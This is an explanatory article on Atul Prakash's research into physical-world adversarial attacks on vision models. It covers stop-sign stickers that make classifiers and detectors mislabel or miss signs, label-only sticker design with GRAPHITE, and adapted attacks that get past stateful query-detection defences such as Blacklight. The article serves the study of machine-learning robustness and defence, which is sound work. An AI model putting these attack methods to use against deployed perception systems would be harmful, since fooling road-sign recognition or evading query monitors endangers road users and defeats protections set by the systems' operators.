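# Atul Prakash on physical-world adversarial attacks and the robustness of deployed machine learning

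## Prakash's career and the question of physical attacks in mid-2017

Atul Prakash is a professor at the University of Michigan, where he chairs the computer science and engineering division. His field is computer security, and since 2017 much of his work has dealt with how attackers can make machine learning models fail. Outside that field, he is known for an experiment with a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a model trained to classify road signs labelled it a Speed Limit 45 sign. Prakash was one of nine authors from several institutions. The University of Michigan says the work originated in his group.

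Prakash came to machine learning late. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned a degree in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 1989. He joined Michigan that year, became a full professor in 2001 and has chaired the division since July 2024. His early papers are about distributed simulation and software that lets several people edit the same document. By the mid-1990s he and his students were publishing on security. Their topics included limiting what a downloaded program may do, detecting data leaking through web traffic, and finding permissions that are broader than necessary.

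### From smart homes to machine learning

A 2016 study of SmartThings best shows how this background led to the stop sign. SmartThings, a Samsung-owned system, connects door locks, alarms and sensors in a home and runs apps written by outside developers. For *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Prakash worked with Earlence Fernandes, then his doctoral student, who led the study, and Jaeyeon Jung of Microsoft Research. They examined the source code of 499 apps and looked for design flaws, which are much harder to fix once hundreds of apps depend on the design. They did not try to break into the company's servers or the hub in the house because they reasoned that the company could patch bugs there.

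They found that 55% of the apps held rights over devices that their code never used, and that the system had given 43% of them whole groups of functions they had not asked for. An app that asked only to read a door lock's battery level also received the lock's internal messages, which contained new PIN codes in plain text. In an interview with Moore (2016) for *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system*, Prakash compared this to letting someone into your office to change a lightbulb and finding that they also have access to your filing cabinets.

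Of the four attacks the team built, the fake alarm most resembles the stickers, because it fed a false report about the world to a program that was working as designed. Devices in SmartThings report what they sense by sending messages called events. Any app could send an event under another device's name, and the app that received it could not check where it came from. The researchers wrote an app with no special permissions that forged a carbon monoxide warning, which caused a legitimate alarm app, downloaded from the store, to set off the siren. They never took control of the carbon monoxide detector and had no permission to operate the siren.

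SmartThings called the vulnerabilities hypothetical, said its approval process had kept them from affecting any customer, and said it had already made updates. The researchers had told the company about the vulnerabilities in December 2015. When they tried the PIN code attack again a few weeks before publication in May 2016, it still worked, according to Moore. Prakash said the system was fine as a hobby, but "I wouldn't use it where security is paramount."

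A year later the same group made the connection to machine learning in print. In the survey article *Internet of Things Security Research*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), with Prakash as last author, wrote a few sentences about models that control physical processes. Their example was a tampered image that makes an autonomous vehicle mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. They ran no experiment of their own and referred readers elsewhere for the details. They also noted that security researchers had long used machine learning as a tool, for instance to detect malware, but had only recently begun to secure the models themselves.

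All four people who wrote that article later worked on the stop-sign paper. Three of them were Prakash's doctoral students. According to his home page, Fernandes (PhD 2017) is now at the University of California, San Diego, Amir Rahmati (PhD 2017) is at Stony Brook University, and Kevin Eykholt (PhD 2018) is at IBM. Eykholt shared first authorship of the stop-sign paper with Ivan Evtimov of the University of Washington.

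### Adversarial examples, and who could make one

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a stop sign "stop". Someone then makes a small, calculated change to the picture, and the model labels it "yield", although any driver would still see a stop sign. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to "optical illusions for machines".

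The model is a function f that gives the picture x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that is close to x but gets a different label. If any wrong label will do, so that f(x′) ≠ y, the attack is untargeted. If the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", the attack is targeted and succeeds only when f(x′) equals that label. Targeted attacks are harder, and they are also more worrying in driving, because a car that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign may not stop.

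How the attacker finds x′ depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its structure and weights, so they can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel pushes it towards the wrong answer. In a black-box attack, they see only its outputs, which may be just the final label (the "hard-label" case). One workaround, called transfer, is to build a perturbation on their own model and hope it also works on the target.

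Much of the later argument about the stop sign concerned the difference between image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to a single sign and gives it one label from a list. A detector, such as the widely used YOLO, receives the whole street scene and has to locate the sign as well as label it. YOLO divides the image into a grid and estimates, for each cell, the edges of an object, the probability that an object is present, and what the object is. An attacker can therefore defeat a detector by making it miss the sign, even without making it mislabel the sign.

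Most research on adversarial examples up to 2017 assumed an attacker who could edit the digital image. For a car that is a strong assumption, because anyone who can change the pixels between the camera and the model already has access to the car's computer and has easier ways to cause a crash. Eykholt and colleagues instead considered an attacker who has no control over the vehicle but can alter the objects it relies on, such as road signs. Signs stand unguarded in public places, and putting a sticker on one requires no hacking. The sticker affects every passing vehicle that uses a vulnerable model.

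An obvious objection is that an attacker could just as well steal the sign or paint over it. Quartz raised a version of this in July 2017, suggesting that a black marker and some poster board might work as well as a calculated attack. Eykholt and colleagues' answer is that people are used to graffiti on signs and ignore it, so a perturbation shaped like graffiti could stay up without anyone suspecting its purpose.

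Their attacker was less realistic in another respect, because the attack was white-box and required the weights of the model in the car. They argued that an attacker could get a close approximation by reverse engineering the vehicle, and that defenders should know what the strongest attacker can do. They based the first argument on other researchers' work on copying models and did not try it on a car. The second is a good reason to study the white-box case.

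Unlike a digital attacker, a physical attacker cannot alter the background of the picture or choose where the camera will be. Faint changes that work well in a digital file may not register on a camera, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. In the summer of 2017, it was an open question whether any perturbation could survive these conditions.

### The case for not worrying

Researchers had already shown that some adversarial examples could survive printing. One team had printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still got them wrong. Another had fooled face recognition with printed glasses. In both cases the camera was close and took one photograph of each image. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois examined what happens when the camera moves. They reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in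 Object Detection* (2017) that the attack fails when the distance changes.

They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign and perturbed each in three ways, all white-box attacks on YOLO:

- The fast sign method takes a single step. With J as the model's error, it computes X + ε·sign(∇J), which shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the error. They set ε to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, a large and plainly visible change.
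- The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps and, after each, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original.
- The L-BFGS method, named after the optimisation routine it uses, searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong output.

They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, they treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres on the road. The table shows the share of prints in which YOLO detected a stop sign, with the rate relative to the unaltered prints in brackets.

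| Print | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign | 57% (88%) | 29% (104%) |
| Iterative | 29% (45%) | 27% (96%) |
| L-BFGS | 34% (52%) | 33% (118%) |

Lu and colleagues emphasized the iterative attack. It cut detection to 45% of the normal rate close up, but only to 96% from 1.5 m. They attributed the difference to the pattern being too fine for the camera to resolve from further away.

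The raw percentages are less reassuring than the relative ones. YOLO detected 29% of the perturbed signs at the short distance and 27% at the long one, while its detection rate for unaltered signs fell from 65% to 28%. At the long distance, it already missed almost three-quarters of the unaltered signs, which left the attack little room to reduce detection further.

Lu and colleagues also reported a fairer measure, the destruction rate, which leaves out signs that YOLO misses even without an attack. For the iterative attack, it rose from 32% to 86%. This supports their claim, but the 86%, measured at 1.5 m, is about 24 of 28 signs, and those 28 were presumably the clearest pictures in the set.

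One of their own results showed the opposite. They had also made perturbed signs to fool a classifier, and they tested these prints with YOLO too. For the fast sign version, relative detection fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m, so this attack grew stronger with distance. They attributed this to the pattern, which was coarser and so easier for the camera to capture from further away. They concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and less well when the camera is closer or further away. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign, so a simple majority vote over the frames should give the right answer.

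They tried this on a road by fixing printed signs to a real stop sign and driving towards it in a Lincoln MKZ with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely got the perturbed signs wrong. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames, which they thought was an ordinary error. The test used perturbed versions of only a few signs, and they said the camera never came close enough for the perturbation to register.

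They acknowledged other limits. Their attack was designed to suppress everything YOLO outputs, including the positions of boxes unrelated to the stop sign, which wasted effort and could have weakened the attack. They had barely tested the effect of angle. Most importantly, all three methods compute a perturbation for one fixed image rather than searching for one that works from several viewpoints, so the experiments could not show that no such perturbation exists.

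Lu and colleagues were less confident in the paper's text than its title suggests. They asked whether someone could build an adversarial example that works under many or most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, there was a good prospect that adversarial examples would be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

Other researchers soon disagreed. Ian Goodfellow of Google, who wrote much of the early work on the subject, told Quartz that the perturbations in the Illinois experiments did "clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for different angles from the start.

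Within days, Athalye (2017) described an attack that survived changes in scale and angle in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI. He first confirmed the Illinois group's point about ordinary adversarial examples. A classifier labelled his picture of a cat a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". He then searched for a perturbation that would fool the model across many randomly resized copies of the image instead of just one, and later across copies that were also rotated, shifted and overlaid with noise. The resulting picture kept its wrong label under all of these changes, and a printed version fooled the classifier as the camera moved around it. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) wrote up the method the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

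David Forsyth, the professor on the Illinois team, told Quartz that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed'". Athalye had shown that a perturbation could survive a change of viewpoint, but he had done so on a classifier, using a picture of a cat. He had not tried a road sign outdoors, or a detector.

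## The stop-sign attacks on classifiers and detectors, 2017 to 2018

The stop-sign team took a road sign outdoors. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the stop-sign paper, described Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an algorithm for designing changes to a sign that keep working as the camera moves.

### How RP2 works

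RP2 searches for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is the mask, a grid the size of the image with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes any change outside the permitted area, so the perturbation never depends on the background. The first term measures the size of the remaining change, and λ sets the weight of that term. A larger λ produces a fainter perturbation but makes it harder to fool the model.

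NPS stands for non-printability score, which the team borrowed from the researchers who had fooled face recognition with printed glasses. For each colour in the perturbation, the score multiplies its distances from all the colours a printer can produce, then adds up the products. If the printer can match a colour exactly, one of the distances is zero, so the product is too. Colours far from every printable colour raise the score.

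In the last term, which is the attack itself, f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is the gap between the classifier's output and that label. The xᵢ are real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles (the team used 34 for their posters), and Tᵢ moves and turns the perturbation to fit the sign in each one. Because RP2 averages J over all the photographs, a perturbation that works in only a few of them scores badly. Athalye had generated his variations by computer, while the stop-sign team got distance and angle from real photographs and simulated other effects, such as changes in lighting.

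### Making the perturbation look like graffiti

The team's first mask was an octagon covering the whole stop sign. With so many pixels available, RP2 needed only faint changes, and the printed result looked like a faded sign. But an attacker would have to paste a full-size poster over the real sign.

They then tried stickers in the shape of the words "LOVE" and "HATE". These worked less well, and the team suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that mattered little to the classifier. To find the parts that did matter, they went back to the octagonal mask and changed the first term to an L1 norm, which penalises the number of altered pixels more than the strength of the alteration. This shrank the perturbation to a few small regions, which they covered with rectangles to make a new mask. For one classifier, the result was a set of solid black and white blocks, which they called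 abstract art.

The team did some of the work by hand. White stickers on ordinary paper did not photograph as pure white, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking the images blended the stickers into the pixels around them, so they cut the stickers larger than RP2 had specified. Other researchers have found the placement step hard to reuse. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reports that the placement code was not public and that reusing the published stop-sign positions gave poor success rates.

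The team did not test whether people dismiss such stickers as vandalism. They thought the assumption was reasonable and left a user study to future work.

### Results on two road-sign classifiers

The team knew of no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained one, LISA-CNN, a small network that sorts 17 types of American sign and got 91% of its test images right. For a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, they took a published design and trained it on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. Its test accuracy was 95.7%. Both classifiers work on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The target label for the attacks was Speed Limit 45 on LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 on GTSRB-CNN.

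Testing had two stages. In the stationary test, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60° when close up and only straight on at 25 feet or more. A position counted as a success if the classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly from there and gave the altered sign the target label. In the drive-by test, a team member held the sign in a mostly empty car park while others drove towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone mounted in the car. The team then classified every tenth frame.

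| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | – |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

In the graffiti test, LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered sign correctly from all 15 positions, so all 15 count towards the success rate. With the stickers on, it labelled the sign Speed Limit 45 from 10 positions, Stop from four and Yield from one. Only Speed Limit 45, the target label, counts as a success, so the rate is 10/15, or 66.7%. Counting any wrong label would give 11/15. The attack worked from only three of the eight positions at 5 or 10 feet, but from all seven positions further away.

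The attack's failures close to the sign matter less than failures farther away would, because a driver or a car has to react earlier. The team put the minimum stopping distance at 30 mph at about 45 feet. All 15 stationary positions were closer than that, so the drive-by test is more relevant than the stationary one. In the drive-by test, the art stickers failed only within about 5 feet of the sign. The samples are small, with the drive-by figures for the art stickers based on 65 frames and the perfect stationary score on 15 photographs. LISA-CNN misclassified some of those photographs by a narrow margin. From 5 feet at 45°, it gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 37% and Stop 31%.

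The bigger limits are that this was a white-box attack on classifiers the team had trained themselves, and that they cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. In the final version, published in 2018 at the computer vision conference CVPR, Eykholt and colleagues reported results for partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. With these crops, the art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time on LISA-CNN. On GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. So careful cropping had helped the targeted attack, but the classifiers still failed without it. In a later project, *GRAPHITE* (2020), the group took its crops from an object detector.

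### The objection from Illinois

The Illinois group objected that a car has to find signs in images no one has cropped for it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published in October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the attack team's photographs and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs from the attack paper, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, saying the effect was too strong for significance testing to be worthwhile.

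They argued that the cropping explained much of the original result. If someone crops tightly to a sign and resizes the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign 40 feet away fills the frame like one 5 feet away, though less sharply, and much of the slant disappears. The cropping therefore removed most of the variation that RP2 seemed to have overcome. A detector's own boxes are rarely tight, so the pattern would land in a different place within the box from one frame to the next. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box.

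The argument about cropping was good, and the later random-crop figures partly support it. The detector test is weaker evidence than it looks, because RP2 had computed the stickers for LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN. Lu and colleagues were in effect testing whether those stickers would transfer to two very different models. The failure to transfer is little evidence of how stickers computed for YOLO would perform.

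Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune. They thought a pattern that fooled a detector occasionally, under the right conditions, was more likely to exist than one that worked under all conditions.

### Attacks built for detectors

Three of the four Illinois researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon produced a counterexample themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and marked the sign's eight corners in frames from each. Using frames from 12 of the videos, they computed patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score, much as RP2 does for a classifier. All three patterns worked when the researchers pasted them into video digitally.

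The two milder patterns had little effect when printed and fixed to a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the first in 65% of frames, against 58% for an ordinary stop sign nearby. The third, far more garish pattern reduced detection to 37%, against 74% for the ordinary sign. That comparison probably understates the effect, since the ordinary sign was only 20 inches across and the altered one was 30. The effect also varied with the background. Detection rates for the altered and ordinary signs were 17% and 92% in front of trees, but 49% and 63% in front of the sky. Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a sticker-sized area. This worked only occasionally, even digitally, and they concluded that localised attacks fail.

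Later that month, the stop-sign team reported stickers that did fool object detectors. In a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed YOLO v2 missing a real stop sign with two coloured bars stuck to it, and said that the same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames. They gave neither the algorithm nor any success rates. In a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) wrote that YOLO missed the sign in almost all the frames of their video and detected it only from 3 or 4 feet away.

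Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the full account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, in 2018 at WOOT, a security workshop. They had changed RP2 in three ways.

The main change was to the loss J. YOLO v2's grid has 19 × 19 cells with five boxes each, so one image yields 1,805 boxes, each with its own probability of being a stop sign. The new loss is the highest of these probabilities:

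J(x, y) = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, y, f(x)), where y is "stop sign"

If RP2 pushes the highest probability below the detection threshold, all the others are below it too, and the sign disappears from YOLO's output. The team called this untargeted attack a disappearance attack.

Early versions stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, as Lu and colleagues had predicted. The team therefore placed the sign at a random position and rotation in each round of the optimisation. They also replaced the size penalty with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalises speckle and favours smooth patches of colour, which a camera can pick up from further away.

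To test the attack, they started filming 30 feet from the sign and continued until it left the picture, then counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They computed the perturbations only for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
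| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Eykholt and colleagues argued that a real system would act on what it detected in most frames, and that their attack succeeded in most frames. This is true of YOLO v2, but outdoors neither perturbation fooled Faster R-CNN in most frames, and the stickers fell far short. Their version of Faster R-CNN also reports an object only when its confidence is at least 80%, which makes a sign easier to hide. They published no figures for an unaltered sign under the same conditions, although they had included that control in the classifier tests.

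They also tried the reverse, a "creation attack", in which stickers make YOLO v2 detect stop signs that do not exist. The optimisation first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains some object, then raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. The team put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called the results preliminary and said they had spent much less time on this attack.

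### Which claims held up

By the spring of 2018, researchers had shown that physical patterns could fool a detector, and some of the best evidence came from a third group. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised the Illinois sign as hard even for people to make out against its background, and the December note for relying on a short-range indoor video. They printed whole stop signs with a pattern in the red area only, set each beside a real sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected the altered signs as stop signs in 1 of 380 frames, 0 of 421 and 0 of 340.

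These signs were conspicuous enough that Chen and colleagues said people would probably notice them. But researchers still use the method. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a sign of this kind that fooled a test vehicle's object detector from 20 and 25 metres, although a second model in the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it.

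In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the stop-sign team's sticker attack on YOLO v2. Using the original outdoor set-up, they got a success rate of 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. They also ran a version of the control missing from the original test. YOLO v2 detected an unaltered sign in every frame up to 10 metres, which covers the original test's 30 feet, so the stickers caused most of the misses.

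Wang and colleagues then filmed from the road with the sign at the roadside, where signs normally stand, instead of heading straight for it. YOLO v2 now detected the stickered sign in 90% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and slightly more often than the clean sign at 10 to 20 metres. The attack's overall success rate was still 71.2%, but most of that came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 could not detect a clean stop sign either. In their driving simulations, the stickers never made a car run the sign.

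This is close to what the Illinois group had expected in October 2017, a pattern that works under the right conditions. It also counts against the stop-sign team's blog post, which called the detector stickers "robust to changing distances and angles". The CVPR paper's narrower claim, which covers only classifiers, has held up better: a few stickers on a real sign can make a classifier give a label of the attacker's choosing from many positions. In the detector experiments, the team made the detector miss the stop sign and left making it mislabel the sign to future work. YOLO v2 could not have labelled it Speed Limit 45 anyway, because speed limit signs were not among the 80 kinds of object it was trained to recognise.

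The Illinois group's warning about printing still applies to attacks designed without printing in mind. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that a digitally designed patch cut YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign from 1.00 to 0.82 when added to the image file, but only to 0.99 when printed.

Poor transfer between models remained the main weakness of these attacks. In the December note, the stop-sign team described the success rate against Faster R-CNN as "relatively high", which is hard to reconcile with 18.9% outdoors. Chen and colleagues tested photographs of their untargeted sign on seven other detectors, and six of them detected a stop sign in all 15 pictures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists poor transfer among the main limits of physical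 attacks. An attacker without access to the model in the car would need another way to design the stickers.

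## Black-box attacks, defences and deepfake detection, 2019 to 2024

Prakash's group developed *GRAPHITE*, a method for designing adversarial stickers using only the labels a model returns. Ryan Feng, then Prakash's doctoral student, was the first author, and his co-authors were at Michigan and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They released an early version in February 2020 and published the final one in 2022 at EuroS&P, a security conference. During the same period, the group also designed defences and tested those of other researchers.

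### Stickers designed from labels alone

RP2 needed the model's weights, and the stop-sign team had worked out the sticker positions partly by hand. GRAPHITE removes both limits. It looks for a mask M and a perturbation δ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ‖M‖₀ − average over t of [F(t(x + M·δ)) = y*]

‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels the attacker may change, F is the classifier, x is the picture of the sign, and λ and y* mean the same as in RP2. Each t simulates a different view of the sign, with its own angle (up to 50°), distance, lighting and focus. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gives the target label and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of simulated views in which the attack works, which the team called transform-robustness.

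This average lets an attacker work with labels alone. A single label is a poor guide because changing a few pixels rarely alters it. But over 100 simulated views, the same change might lower the share from 84% to 81%, so the attacker can see that it did harm.

The team proved that finding the best mask is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known. GRAPHITE approximates the best mask by laying a picture of the target sign over the whole stop sign, then cutting away small squares of the picture as long as the attack still works in enough views. The remaining part becomes the sticker area, and a second stage adjusts its colours.

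The team ran GRAPHITE on a German road-sign classifier taken from the stop-sign project. Across all 1,806 pairings of a real sign with a false label, the attack worked in 77.8% of simulated views on average. It altered 16.6% of the image and used 126,000 queries. The team also added simulated views to an existing label-only attack and tested it on a smaller set of pairs. That attack needed almost two million queries and altered 59% of the image. GRAPHITE did worst on triangular signs. It never made the classifier label a yield sign as a stop sign, perhaps because an octagon does not fit inside the triangle.

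GRAPHITE normally uses about half its queries to rank squares by importance, so that it can remove the least important first. Removing them in random order gave almost the same result (76.4% of views) with 62,000 queries.

For the physical test, the team put printed stickers on a stop sign and took 70 photographs in each lighting condition, then filmed the sign from a moving car. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

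| Target label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Turn Left Ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% |

The third attack, reported in an appendix, did as well as the others in simulation but failed completely in daylight. The team blamed a patch of pure blue, which printed badly and which the simulated lighting changes did not alter. Digitally darkening the outdoor photographs raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9%, which supports that explanation.

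These results are limited evidence about cars for two reasons. The team used the detector YOLOv3 to crop most of the pictures, so YOLOv3 was still finding the altered stop sign, and the attack fooled only the classifier that came after it. The attacker also has to submit about 126,000 pictures and read the answers, which is easy with an online service but much harder with a camera built into a car. The abstract mentions a version that needs an average of 566 queries and succeeds on 92.2% of pairs, but an attack counted as a success if it fooled the classifier in even one simulated view. Averaged over all pairs, this version fooled the classifier in 19.9% of views.

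The team's stickers around the edges of two expired licence plates made the free version of OpenALPR, a complete plate-reading product, misread the plates in 82.5% and 67.5% of photographs. GRAPHITE also bypassed PatchGuard, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against sticker attacks. PatchGuard's designers had mainly considered a single patch, whereas GRAPHITE spreads its changes around.

### Making robust training cheaper

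The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary pictures. The aim is to find the model f that minimises

average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

where L is the model's error and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the expensive part, since finding a strong perturbation takes many steps and the trainer must do it again for every picture in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the cost on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Ordinary training took 55 minutes. Adversarial training took almost 34 hours, of which 30 went on computing attacks.

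Haizhong Zheng, another of Prakash's doctoral students, and his co-authors noticed that a model changes little from one epoch to the next. Adversarial examples made for one epoch's model were nearly as effective against the models from later epochs. They therefore saved each perturbation and started from it in the next epoch, so a single step per epoch gradually built up a strong attack.

Training normally crops and flips the pictures at random, which would leave the saved perturbation in the wrong place, so the method reverses the crop or flip before saving. The model also changes quickly early in training, so old perturbations soon stop being useful. On CIFAR-10, the method discards them every ten epochs.

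| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Time | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 attack steps | 2,027 min | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| Reused perturbations, 1 step | 134 min | 85.7% | 51.0% |
| Reused perturbations, 10 steps | 690 min | 83.8% | 54.3% |

The one-step version took a fifteenth of the time and gave a somewhat more robust model, though its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the gain in robustness over an earlier fast method was negligible (43.5% against 43.4% under the strongest attack).

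This made adversarial training more practical, but even the best CIFAR-10 model in the table got almost half the attacked pictures wrong. These attacks could change every pixel by at most about 8 levels out of 255, unlike the stop-sign stickers, which change a few pixels by a lot. *GRAPHITE* suggests training on its own sticker attacks as future work.

Adversarial training also has to be repeated for each new model. In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019), Pratik Vaishnavi, Eykholt, Prakash and Rahmati tried to avoid this by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Placed in front of a classifier, an autoencoder can remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the picture, and in principle the same autoencoder could protect many classifiers. Another group had tried a similar method a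 few months earlier. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) reports that an autoencoder trained with three classifiers also protected a fourth with a very different design, though on handwritten digits, which are among the easiest pictures to defend. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati later published more work on transferring and certifying robustness, without Prakash.

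### Defences that store past queries

An attack like GRAPHITE sends a model thousands of nearly identical pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed detecting attacks by looking for this pattern. They pointed out that existing black-box defences judged each query separately, and argued that a defender gains an advantage by keeping a history of queries.

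A stateful defence reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and rejects the query or bans the account if the fingerprint is too close to that of an earlier query. Blacklight, a leading example from 2022, rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes hashes (short codes) of many overlapping segments and keeps 50 of them. It treats two pictures as a match if they share enough hashes. Blacklight compares queries from all users together, so opening extra accounts does not help an attacker. It clears its records about once a day, and its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need around three years to complete an attack.

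The difficulty is that honest users also send similar pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this into a formula. Prakash was the last author. Let α_fp be the share of honest queries the defence blocks and α_det the share of attack queries it catches. Then

α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) )

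δ is the random change between one attack query and the next, and M is the average distance between two non-attack pictures. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the fingerprint can scale the distance between two pictures. Allowing more false alarms raises the right-hand side and so raises the limit on detection, while larger changes between attack queries lower the limit.

The formula gives the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Honest pictures usually differ far more than successive attack queries do, so the limit is often close to 100% and rules out very little. The formula also assumes that fingerprints change smoothly with the picture, but Blacklight's do not. Hooda and colleagues' measurements are more useful. On samples of up to a million images, they found that catching more attack queries always meant blocking more honest ones, for both Blacklight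 and a second defence, PIHA. They also found that queries that are further apart are harder to catch but give the attacker a worse estimate of which way to change the picture.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four stateful defences protect a model in practice. Each rejected query reveals something about how similar queries can be before the defence rejects them, and an attacker can use this information in later queries. The team adapted six known attacks to do so and ran each on 100 samples per task. The table gives the success rate of the best of the six attacks, before and after adaptation, for the three defences that reject queries.

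| Defence | Task | Best standard attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| Blacklight | Recognising faces | 0% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% |
| PIHA | Recognising faces | 39% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Detecting malware | 91% | 100% |

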